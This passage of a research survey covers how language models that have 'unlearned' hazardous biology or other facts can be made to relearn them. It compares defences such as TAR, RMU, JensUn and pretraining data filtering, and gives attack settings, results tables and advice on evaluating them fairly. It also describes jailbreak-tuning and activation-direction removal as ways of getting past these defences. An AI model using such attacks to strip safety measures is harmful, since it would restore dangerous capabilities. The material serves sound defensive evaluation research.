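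Qi and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone could defeat both TAR and RepNoise. The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran the attack five times, keeping the published model, data and settings. Results also changed a lot with the fine-tuning software, slight adjustments to the attack settings, and the wording around the test questions.

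Tamirisa and colleagues found two mistakes in their own work. A bug in a software library had replaced their random seeds with a default one, so the attacks in their tests presented data only in orders already used in TAR's training. Their retain set also contained a lot of hazardous biology, which left the model vulnerable to changes in the prompt. This weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and trained new models. With the seeds corrected, TAR still consistently resisted the attacks for 500 steps, but its results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

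Rosati and colleagues got past TAR in 66 steps, with far fewer examples per step. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because TAR had trained against rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$ and also failed in about 66 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$. The likelier reason is the choice of data, since TAR's simulated attackers mostly trained on biology passages, while Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions.

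Hossain and colleagues tested TAR and four other defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on refusal of harmful requests. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. After they searched for the best attack settings, every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. That attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak, such as a trigger phrase or an unusual style. The experiment didn't test whether lost knowledge can be recovered, but TAR's designers had also applied it to refusal, and it failed there too when the attack settings were properly searched.

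### Defences that change where unlearning happens

TAR is expensive because it has to simulate whole attacks. Fan and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to prepare for them, called sharpness-aware unlearning, which considers any small change $\delta$ to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The inner maximum is the weight change of size $\rho$ or less that brings back the most unwanted knowledge. The method estimates this change with a single step in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, then adjusts the weights so that the model would still have forgotten after it. The aim is to reach a region where small changes in any direction have little effect, whereas ordinary unlearning can stop at a point where a tiny change undoes it.

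The longest biology attack that O'Brien's survey lists for Fan and colleagues had 15 steps of four examples each. In Rosati's larger test, the sharpness-aware version of NPO did little better than plain NPO, lasting 43 steps rather than 40 at each model's weakest learning rate. Flatness protects against weight changes up to about size $\rho$, and an attacker can exceed that by continuing to train.

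*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes easy relearning to changes in the dominant directions of a model's activations and proposes changing the minor directions instead. The idea is plausible, but neither Rosati's sweep nor the one in *Distance Is Not Enough* includes the method.

*Distance Is Not Enough* starts from weights instead of activations. Earlier research had suggested that unlearning lasts longer when it moves a model's weights further from their original values. The paper argues that it matters more *which* weights move. Its method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), sets 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero. It picks weights that matter for the forget set but little for the retain set, using the score

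$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon}.$$

$W_{ij}$ is a weight, and $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active its input is on forget and retain examples. FRP ranks weights by this score, penalizing those that matter to the retain set and favoring large ones.

This might resist some attacks because fine-tuning changes $W_{ij}$ in proportion to the activity of its input. If that input is inactive on the attacker's data, training can't restore the weight. The protection weakens when the attacker has examples from the forget set, because those make the input active again.

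The paper compared FRP with an older pruning method that had moved the weights almost exactly as far, testing both on facts about invented authors. The attacker trained on both forget and retain data. Recovery, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.049 for FRP and 0.144 for the older method, so distance alone can't explain the difference. FRP damaged the model's general usefulness more than the older method did, but among equally useful versions, it also allowed only about a fifth to a half as much recovery as RMU.

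### When stronger settings recover less

*Distance Is Not Enough* also varied the attack, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It measured extraction strength, which is close to 1 if the model can complete an answer when given almost none of it, and close to 0 if the model needs nearly all of it. The clean model in the table below was never trained on the forgotten authors. An epoch is one pass over the attacker's data.

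| Attack | Clean model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 epoch at $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 1 epoch at $10^{-5}$ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 1 epoch at $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 1 epoch at $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 1 epoch at $10^{-4}$ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
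| 3 epochs at $10^{-5}$ | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 epochs at $10^{-5}$ | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 epochs at $10^{-5}$ | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

A higher learning rate helps the attacker only up to a point. Fine-tuning recovered almost none of the unlearned facts from the RMU model at the lowest rate and many of them at $2\times10^{-5}$. At $10^{-4}$, RMU seemed durable again, but the attack was also badly damaging the models. Even the clean model's general usefulness score fell from 0.593 to 0.446. Testing only the highest rate would have made RMU look nearly as good as never having learned the facts.

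Longer training at a moderate learning rate recovered more every time. Five epochs at $10^{-5}$ brought RMU to 0.936, while one epoch at five times that rate brought it only to 0.358, although the learning rates summed over training were about the same. A bigger budget lets the attacker take small, safe steps for as long as necessary. Longer training mattered most for NPO and FRP, which no single-epoch attack brought above 0.27 at any learning rate.

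FRP reached 0.203 after three epochs, while the clean model, which never learned the facts, passed that score somewhere between five and ten. FRP therefore needed between 0.3 and 0.6 times as many epochs as the clean model, at this one learning rate. RMU reached 0.461 in a single epoch, and the clean model hadn't reached that score after ten, so RMU needed less than 0.1 times as many. FRP comes closer to real removal than RMU does, but it still relearns faster than the clean model.

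The paper's separate comparison of optimizers doesn't quite support its conclusion that the choice of optimizer matters more than the learning rate, because all five optimizer settings were run at $10^{-4}$. That rate is too high for AdamW, which recovered only 0.134 from RMU there but 0.611 at $2\times10^{-5}$. Adagrad, an older optimizer, recovered 0.597 at $10^{-4}$, which is far more than AdamW at the same rate but about the same as AdamW at $2\times10^{-5}$. An unsuitable rate may also explain why stochastic gradient descent failed, since it lacks AdamW's rescaling of each step and often needs a much higher rate.

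Rosati and colleagues also tried newer optimizers that account for the curvature or geometry of the training problem, but these were not always stronger attacks than AdamW. With one of them, Muon, the ELM model scored 29% on WMDP-Bio after 765 steps at Muon's lowest learning rate. At five times that rate, it passed 60% after about 316 steps, compared with about 20 for AdamW.

### What a fair sweep includes

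To test models fairly, evaluators have to search for the attack that works best against each one. The experiments above suggest what that search should cover.

The learning rates tested should range from too low for the attack to work to high enough that training damages the model. Rosati and colleagues tested such a range and found that no attack succeeded within 510 steps below $10^{-6}$ and that training became unstable above $3\times10^{-5}$. Each optimizer needs its own range, and so does each model, since a single epoch of fine-tuning recovered the most knowledge from RMU at $2\times10^{-5}$ and from FRP at $5\times10^{-5}$. Runs at low rates also need more steps, or a slow attack will look like a strong defence.

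Evaluators should run each setting several times with the data in different orders, and report the most successful run as well as the average. This matters most for defences such as TAR that train against simulated attacks, because a test can accidentally repeat the training conditions.

The attacked model must also still be useful. When Hossain and colleagues raised the permitted loss of general ability from 10% to 20%, models scored as more harmful. With no limit, some models seemed very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers dangerous. A limit that is too strict rules out attacks that a real attacker would accept, so it helps to report results at more than one limit.

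Damage before the attack can also make a model look more thoroughly unlearned than it is. *Distance Is Not Enough* describes a model whose usefulness score had fallen to zero after gradient ascent. One epoch of fine-tuning on forget and retain data restored its usefulness to 0.601 and its extraction strength to 0.486, so much of the knowledge came back along with the model's general ability.

The opposite mistake is to count a model as durable when it never forgot anything. In the paper, adding random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model barely changed its score on hazardous computer-security questions. Fine-tuning on unrelated data then lowered that score from 56.2% to 53.5%. Someone looking only at the change from fine-tuning would see no recovery and might call the model robust. Evaluations therefore need to include scores from before unlearning, after unlearning and after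 the attack.

Even a thorough sweep covers only the attacks someone thought to try, so Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to resist. They compare such statements to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for unlearning would include the data, the range of settings and the number of steps.

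Such a sweep needn't take much compute. Rosati's 15 runs against TAR took about 2,500 steps in total and processed about 15,000 questions, counting repeats, whereas just one of Tamirisa's standard attacks processed 32,000 passages.

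## What changes when the attacker has more of the forgotten data?

More data usually gets the attacker a higher score but makes the score harder to interpret. The attacker in the Quillmere example had 40 of the 200 facts. Someone with all 200 could teach them to any capable model, including one that had never read about the town. Many real attacks fall between these cases. Rosati's attacker, for example, trained the model on most of WMDP-Bio and tested it on the remaining questions. Deeb and Roger point out that some WMDP questions rely on the same pieces of information, so the training questions may have taught the model some of the test answers.

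Researchers can separate recovery from new learning by testing the model on facts that nobody could work out from the attacker's data, or by running the same attack on a clean model and seeing how well it works.

### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger built their October 2024 experiment around independent facts, so that knowing four fifths of them would be no help with the rest. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with 628 for the attacker and 157 for the test:

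- *Years* asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- *MMLU* sorts that exam's subjects into ten groups with little overlap. The attacker gets four groups, the test uses a fifth, and the other five serve as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* is a version of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark with less overlap between questions.
- *Random Birthdays* asks for the birth years of invented people. No model knows these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

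They mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on every wrong answer to each question. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The attack ran for up to six passes at each of six learning rates, and they kept the best result.

The 88% figure for knowledge from original training is the lowest value, across the three sets of real facts, of

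$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same attack}}.$$

This result covers only cases where unlearning cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. Removing that limit didn't make the methods withstand the attack. When Deeb and Roger ran RMU so hard that retain accuracy fell to 25%, the attack still brought accuracy on the held-out years back to a high level. RMU's failure to remove the dates was therefore not due to the need to preserve other knowledge.

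For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, such as the one with invented authors in *Distance Is Not Enough*, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

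A held-out test could also miss knowledge if unlearning suppresses each fact separately. To check, Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Unlearning never touched the layers that had learned the facts, so the facts had to still be there. The retain set contained other birthdays from the same list, which pushed unlearning to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly returned it to 83%.

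So the test can detect fairly selective hiding. A high held-out score is strong evidence of leftover knowledge, but a low score is weaker evidence of removal, because the test might still fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. The design also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can easily divide the ability to write code into independent pieces and give the attacker four fifths of them.

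### How much of a gain is recovery?

Suppose a model answers 70% of held-out questions before unlearning and 30% afterwards. An attack raises its score to 65%. The same attack brings a clean model to 35%.

The attack regained 35 of the 40 lost points, but not all of them came from old knowledge. The clean model reached 35% without any, through exam practice and whatever the attacker's data gave away. The difference between the two attacked models is the part that the attack alone can't explain:

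$$\frac{65-35}{70-30} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75.$$

By this estimate, 30 of the 40 lost points returned because the knowledge was still in the weights. Another five came from the attack itself, and five never returned. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 65/70, or 93%, if the original model still scored 70% after the attack. Their measure is higher partly because it doesn't subtract what a clean model can score. Even a model with none of the knowledge left would get 25% on four-option questions by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%.

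The subtraction assumes that the unlearned model learns new material as readily as the clean one. If unlearning has damaged the model, it may learn less, and the estimate will be too low. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty on their own scores at up to 5.5 points, so sampling error could easily explain a gap of five points but is unlikely to explain one of 30.

On the invented birthdays, a control model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the attack, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that has read about the 20th century can't serve as a clean control for the real facts, so the argument for those depends on the questions being independent.

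The control matters more as the attacker's data grow. If the attacker in the example finds ten times as much text, the unlearned model might now reach 68% and the clean model 60%. The attack is more successful, but only the eight-point gap is now evidence of leftover knowledge. With enough data, both models would reach 70%, and the final scores would no longer distinguish suppression from removal.

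### Training only on what the model should keep

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of those images correctly. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised this to nearly 100%, across a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%, so almost all of the gain was recovered knowledge of those images.

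Two properties of the weights predicted how well a model would resist. One is the distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The other is *linear mode connectivity*, which concerns the models on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If the error stays low all along the line, the two models are connected. An unlearned model that is close to the original and connected to it can plausibly drift back toward it during ordinary training, because the original weights also suit the retain data. Siddiqui and colleagues used this idea to design methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones. But distance can't be the full explanation, because *Distance Is Not Enough* found different amounts of recovery in language models that had moved equally far from their original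 weights.

Attacks using retain data can also work on language models. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) removed 100 little-known historical facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which had answered 76% of questions about them correctly. They then attacked the model for 600 steps, using either 200 general-knowledge questions or the retain set's 400 questions about related events. JensUn in the table is their method.

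| Method | After unlearning | After general questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

After unlearning with gradient difference, training on almost any questions brought back most of the answers. With RMU and the shorter run of JensUn, recovery depended more on the subject of the questions. Only the longer run of JensUn resisted both attacks.

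Training on Wikipedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge to the representation-misdirection models in *Beyond Forgetting*, even though the unlearning had used other Wikipedia text as its retain set. This may not contradict the other results, because Siddiqui's retain images belonged to the same classification task as the forgotten ones, and Singh's retain questions were about, for instance, Pompeii when the forgotten topic was Krakatoa. General Wikipedia articles are much less closely related to virology. How useful retain data are to an attacker seems to depend on the unlearning method and on how closely the data resemble the forget set.

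### Public text about the same subject

Hu and colleagues built the attacker's fine-tuning text from public articles. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them. They checked that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. After fine-tuning on this text, the models answered 70 questions without seeing any answer options, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 10.

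The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning by gradient ascent with LoRA lowered this to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. With NPO, relearning raised the average from 1 to 5.08. Some of this gain may be restored fluency, since the unlearned models often wrote gibberish and training on any sensible text could make them more coherent. But in one example, a model trained on two public articles about influenza gave detailed advice, found in neither article, on making the virus more dangerous.

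Hu and colleagues explain this with a smaller experiment. Most unlearning methods make each token of a forgotten passage less likely but can leave the link between one token and the next intact. Once the attacker restores the start of a passage, the model may be able to continue it.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times, then unlearned the lists. The attacker trained on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", before "Mark". The table shows how often the model then produced "Anthony Mark".

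| Attack steps | Pair appeared once in training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Extra steps helped only when the original link was strong enough. The relevance of the text mattered just as much. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, compared with 20% of the time for a list of English women's names and 9% for gibberish. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so the keyword alone was not enough.

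Hu and colleagues' results also depended on how they measured success. Models unlearned with RMU relearned easily when the test was multiple choice, but the researchers couldn't get them to complete sentences with the forgotten material. Deeb and Roger's RMU results all come from multiple-choice tests, so they show only that the model can again pick out the right answer, not that it can write it.

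### Five examples, even from another subject

*Beyond Forgetting* used attacks based on work by Łucki and colleagues (2024), including fine-tuning on as few as five forget examples. The models had unlearned biology and computer security together, by a method similar to RMU that pushes activations in either a random direction or one associated in the model with a concept such as truthfulness. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.9% before unlearning.

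| Direction | After unlearning | After 5 biology examples | After 5 security examples | After removing the unlearning direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 62.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

With a random direction, five computer-security examples restored almost as much biology as five biology examples. Security examples can't teach a model virology, so this is a very good held-out test even without a clean model. The most likely explanation is that unlearning had suppressed both subjects in the same way, so undoing it for one undid it for the other. Transfer from biology to security was weaker. Five biology examples raised the security score from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning.

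The attack in the last column restored nearly all the biology knowledge in every case, even in the models with concept directions, which look much more durable in the two fine-tuning columns. The researchers compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the direction in which unlearning had shifted them, and removed it. An attacker who already has the original model has no use for this attack, but its success is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there and that fine-tuning on five examples had not recovered it.

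The small attack also didn't suit every model equally well. It used a single learning rate, and on the truthfulness model it lowered the general exam score from 54.9% to 47.4%. That drop looks more like damage from a badly chosen attack than successful unlearning.

### Raw text or exam questions

The form of the attacker's data can matter as well as the amount. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice questions with raw text on the same subjects. They split the forget set into folds, let the attacker train on some, and tested the model on the others.

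Their study also proposes a defence. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses the whole forget set, so an attacker who disables it for one fold disables it for all of them. Layered unlearning tries to create several. With three folds A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C.
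3. Unlearn all three.

An attacker who relearns C should then remove only the last inhibitor, leaving A hidden behind the earlier ones. This happened when the attacker used questions. Ordinary RMU then scored 43% on A, while the layered version scored 26%, about the level of guessing. But relearning A brought C back to 50% with layering and 45% without it. The defence therefore helps only if the attacker has the later folds, and a developer can't choose which part of the data an attacker finds.

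The protection was weaker when the attacker had raw text. After relearning C from text, the layered model scored 36% on A instead of 26%. Against ordinary RMU on WMDP, relearning from text also recovered about five points more than relearning from questions.

Raw text may contain more information than a question, so the model could have learned some of the held-out answers from it. The results for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suggest that this wasn't the main reason for raw text's advantage. If the model had been learning new answers from the text, raw text should have done better than questions against SimNPO too, but both averaged about 51%. The advantage also varied by subject. Against RMU, it was about 13 points on MMLU but only two or three on historical dates, so raw text isn't always the better attack.

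Qian and colleagues repeated the test with four folds, which shows what happens when the attacker has more of the forget set. The table gives average accuracy on fold A after relearning one, two or all three of the other folds.

| Model and attacker's data | One fold | Two folds | Three folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, questions | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| RMU, raw text | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| Layered RMU, questions | 29% | 31% | 31% |
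| Layered RMU, raw text | 43% | 50% | 51% |

Tripling the data added two or three points when the attacker used questions and seven or eight when it used text. Fold A has only about 184 questions, so the smaller gains could be chance. The first fold alone produced most of the recovery, and switching from questions to text helped the attacker more than adding two more folds of questions.

### A method that gave back very little

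The best evidence against easy recovery comes from Singh and colleagues. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions and to keep its original answers to the rest. It measures how far the model is from each target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

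where $P$ and $Q$ are two sets of next-token probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of how much they differ. The reason for choosing JSD is that it starts gently. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The total size of the push on the model's outputs is $2(1-q)$ with the ordinary divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JSD. When $q$ is 0.001, these come to about 2 and 0.007. The ordinary divergence changes the model sharply at the start, before the retain loss has begun to push back. JSD keeps the two in balance, so the developer can train for longer without ruining the model.

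The forgotten facts covered five topics, with 20 questions each: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. A fact counted as recovered if the model correctly answered at least one of many rewordings of the question, which favors the attacker.

Singh and colleagues then gave the attacker part of the forget set. When trained on two topics, the model answered 3 of the 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a separate test on Salem alone, the attacker trained the model for 1,000 steps on 2, 5 or 10 questions. The model then answered 0 of the 18, 1 of the 15 and 1 of the 10 remaining questions, respectively.

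That is far less recovery than Deeb and Roger found. Their explanation for the invented birthdays doesn't apply here, because the model had learned these facts in pretraining. Storing the weights at lower precision, which had revealed hidden knowledge after other unlearning methods, also recovered nothing. JensUn may well remove more knowledge than earlier methods.

But the test sets are small. A result of 9 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 26%, and 1 out of 10 with a rate as high as 45%. If the original model's 76% accuracy was the same across topics, it answered about 46 of the 60 held-out questions correctly, so the attack recovered roughly a fifth of those answers.

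The attack also used many training steps on little data. Two topics amount to 40 questions, so if the batch size was 16, as in the researchers' other attacks, 1,000 steps would have covered each question 400 times. This may mostly teach the model to recite 40 answers. By comparison, Deeb and Roger's attacker trained on 628 facts, at most six times each.

A clean-model control would add little here, since it could only reduce an already small recovery. It would be more useful to see the same attack succeed against a weaker unlearning method. Singh and colleagues compared methods under the attacks with general and retain questions, but they report results only for JensUn under the attack with part of the forget set. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from the method and how much from a weak attack. The learning rate could also matter.

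The choice of facts may also have helped, because weakly learned facts may be easier to remove. Singh and colleagues deliberately picked obscure facts, and the original model was much less confident about them than about the celebrities in another benchmark. In Hu's experiment with names, a pair that had appeared seven times came back easily, but a pair that had appeared once never did. JensUn also removed facts less completely when there were more of them. On the celebrity benchmark, doubling the number of people from 10 to 20 without retuning the method raised the share of questions the model could still answer, before any attack, from 6.1% to 16.9%.

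### More data or more steps?

Attacks with more data often run for longer too. The number of distinct examples $n$, the number of passes over them $e$, the batch size $b$ and the number of steps $S$ are tied together:

$$n \times e = b \times S.$$

If the batch size stays the same, adding examples requires either more training steps or fewer passes over the data. Two of the experiments in the table below fixed the number of passes, so their attacks with more examples also ran for more steps.

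| Experiment | Distinct examples | Steps | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, Salem | 2, 5 or 10 | 1,000 | Data |
| Singh and colleagues, two topics | 40 | 200, 600 or 1,000 | Steps |
| Hu and colleagues, names | Same set | 7, 12 or 17 | Steps |
| Qian and colleagues, four folds of questions | About 184 to 551 | About 370 to 1,100 | Both |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | 5 to 1,000 | 15 to 3,000 | Both |

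Deeb and Roger kept the attacker's 628 facts fixed, so their result doesn't show how recovery grows with data. Singh's attacks with general and retain questions both ran for 600 steps, but the question sets differed in subject as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Of these experiments, only the Salem test varied the amount of data while holding the number of steps constant, and it stopped at ten questions. Its held-out questions also changed each time, because every question given to the attacker was removed from the test set. A better version would keep one fixed set of held-out questions, increase the attacker's data from tens of examples to thousands, and look for the best number of steps at each size.

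As the attacker's data grows, it will eventually include the held-out facts. Someone who collects most of the published papers on a subject will have many of the test answers, and no choice of questions can fully prevent that. For attacks that use a whole corpus, such as O'Brien's, the useful comparison is the relative amount of training needed to relearn the material.

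## Do models trained on filtered data resist for longer?

Models trained on filtered data do resist for longer, but how much longer depends on the test. Filtering removes the unwanted material from the pretraining data, so an attacker has to teach the model that material rather than uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after pretraining. A second group, which studied medical knowledge, found that filtering's advantage over unlearning ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. But Rosati and colleagues raised one of O'Brien's filtered models above 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 126 training steps.

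### A blocklist and a classifier

The main training set had about 410 million documents, too many to check carefully one by one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a filter with a cheap stage and a careful one:

1. A language model read about 15,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set and listed technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After pruning, the list had 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
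2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted biology. It removes everything above a threshold of about 1%.

They combined the stages in two ways. The *strong filter* skips the classifier and discards every flagged document. It removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the set for the final stage of pretraining, which contains more science and question answering. The *weak filter* treats the main set the same way, but in the final stage it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, so it removed only 5.0% of that set.

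The researchers designed both filters to remove more than the hazardous text. On labelled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the targets, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were not targets. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the share of the main set removed fell to 0.9%. The strong filter removes about nine times as much text as that setting would.

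All models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on filtered data went through a little of the remaining text twice. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter increased compute by less than 1%.

### How much biology the test can detect

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues checked how well a model could score using other shortcuts. They showed three larger models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. Removing these leaves the 868 "robust" questions.

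The researchers' other format, called cloze, never shows the model the options together. For each question $q$, they calculate how probable the model finds each possible answer $a$, adjusted for the answer's length $|a|$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}).$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The others, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, only make sense when the options are visible.

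| Model, before any attack | Full test | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely changed general ability, measured as the average score on four unrelated tests. On the cloze questions, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

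The table also shows that there was little hazardous knowledge for filtering to keep out, which can make a defence look complete. Training on all the hazardous text raised scores by only about nine points on the robust questions and 12 on the cloze questions, because the unfiltered model was itself weak. The researchers stopped improving it once it passed 50% on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger and trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% on the cloze questions.

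The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models probably reflects missing biology knowledge rather than less practice at biology exams. When the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them did not change.

### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

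For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues defended the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which Rosati's table lists as representation rerouting. A stronger version added latent adversarial training, in which an automated adversary distorts the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and the model learns to withhold it anyway. They left out TAR because they considered it too compute-intensive and delicate.

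The 10,000-step attack made two passes over the WMDP-Bio forget papers at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Because those papers contain many of the test answers, the attack tests how much training the models need to learn the answers, rather than whether fine-tuning recovers hidden knowledge. The filtered models resisted the attack better than the circuit-breaking models in both question formats.

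The difference between the defences was clearer when the researchers ran the same fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia can recover virology knowledge that a model has suppressed, as other attacks with retain data had done for other subjects, but it can't add much that the model never learned.

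The filtered models did worse than circuit breaking against one attack, in which the researchers used 32 biology questions to find a distortion of the activations that made a model answer correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the distortion brought out general test-taking tricks. This seems the most likely explanation, since 32 questions contain very little virology.

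The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps take little computing, but they expect good data to be harder to get, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. The attacker's data would probably cost well below $200,000, though text more dangerous than these stand-in papers may be harder to find.

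### Past 60% in 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues also ran their exam-question attack on the strongly filtered model, which scored 40.8% before the attack. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its score reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it passed 60% after about 126 steps of six questions each, which is less than one pass through the training questions. The same model had withstood 10,000 steps of other fine-tuning.

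The learning rate clearly mattered within Rosati et al.'s runs. But they note that even the unfiltered version of this model learns nothing below about $10^{-5}$, so the filtered model's survival at that rate is little evidence that filtering helps. The learning rate also can't explain why O'Brien's attack did so much worse, since that attack used two thirds of the successful rate and ran for 79 times as many steps.

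The attackers also used different material, as one trained on research papers and the other trained on questions from the benchmark itself, which also gives the model practice at answering them. But benchmark questions aren't always the stronger attack, since Qian's unlearned models recovered slightly more from raw text.

The best explanation is probably the scoring. Rosati and colleagues used the full test, on which the unfiltered model, which had read all the hazardous text in pretraining, scores only 53%. The filtered model passed 60%, so its gain could not have come only from restoring what the filter removed.

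Exam tricks could account for much of it. The 405 shortcut questions make up 31.8% of the test. If a model learned to answer all of them, it would need only about 41% on the rest to reach 60%:

$$0.318 \times 100\% + 0.682 \times 41.4\% \approx 60\%.$$

The unfiltered model already gets 43% on those remaining questions. The filtered one starts at about 35%, so even if it used every shortcut, it would need to gain another six or seven points, and some of that gain may have come from learning real biology. This is an inference from the two papers' numbers, because Rosati and colleagues report only the total score, but some of O'Brien's other results fit it. The 32-question attack worked only when the options were visible. In another experiment, the researchers added deliberately false biology to a filtered model's training data, and its scores often rose. False statements can't teach correct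 answers, so they too suspected that the model had become better at exploiting the test.

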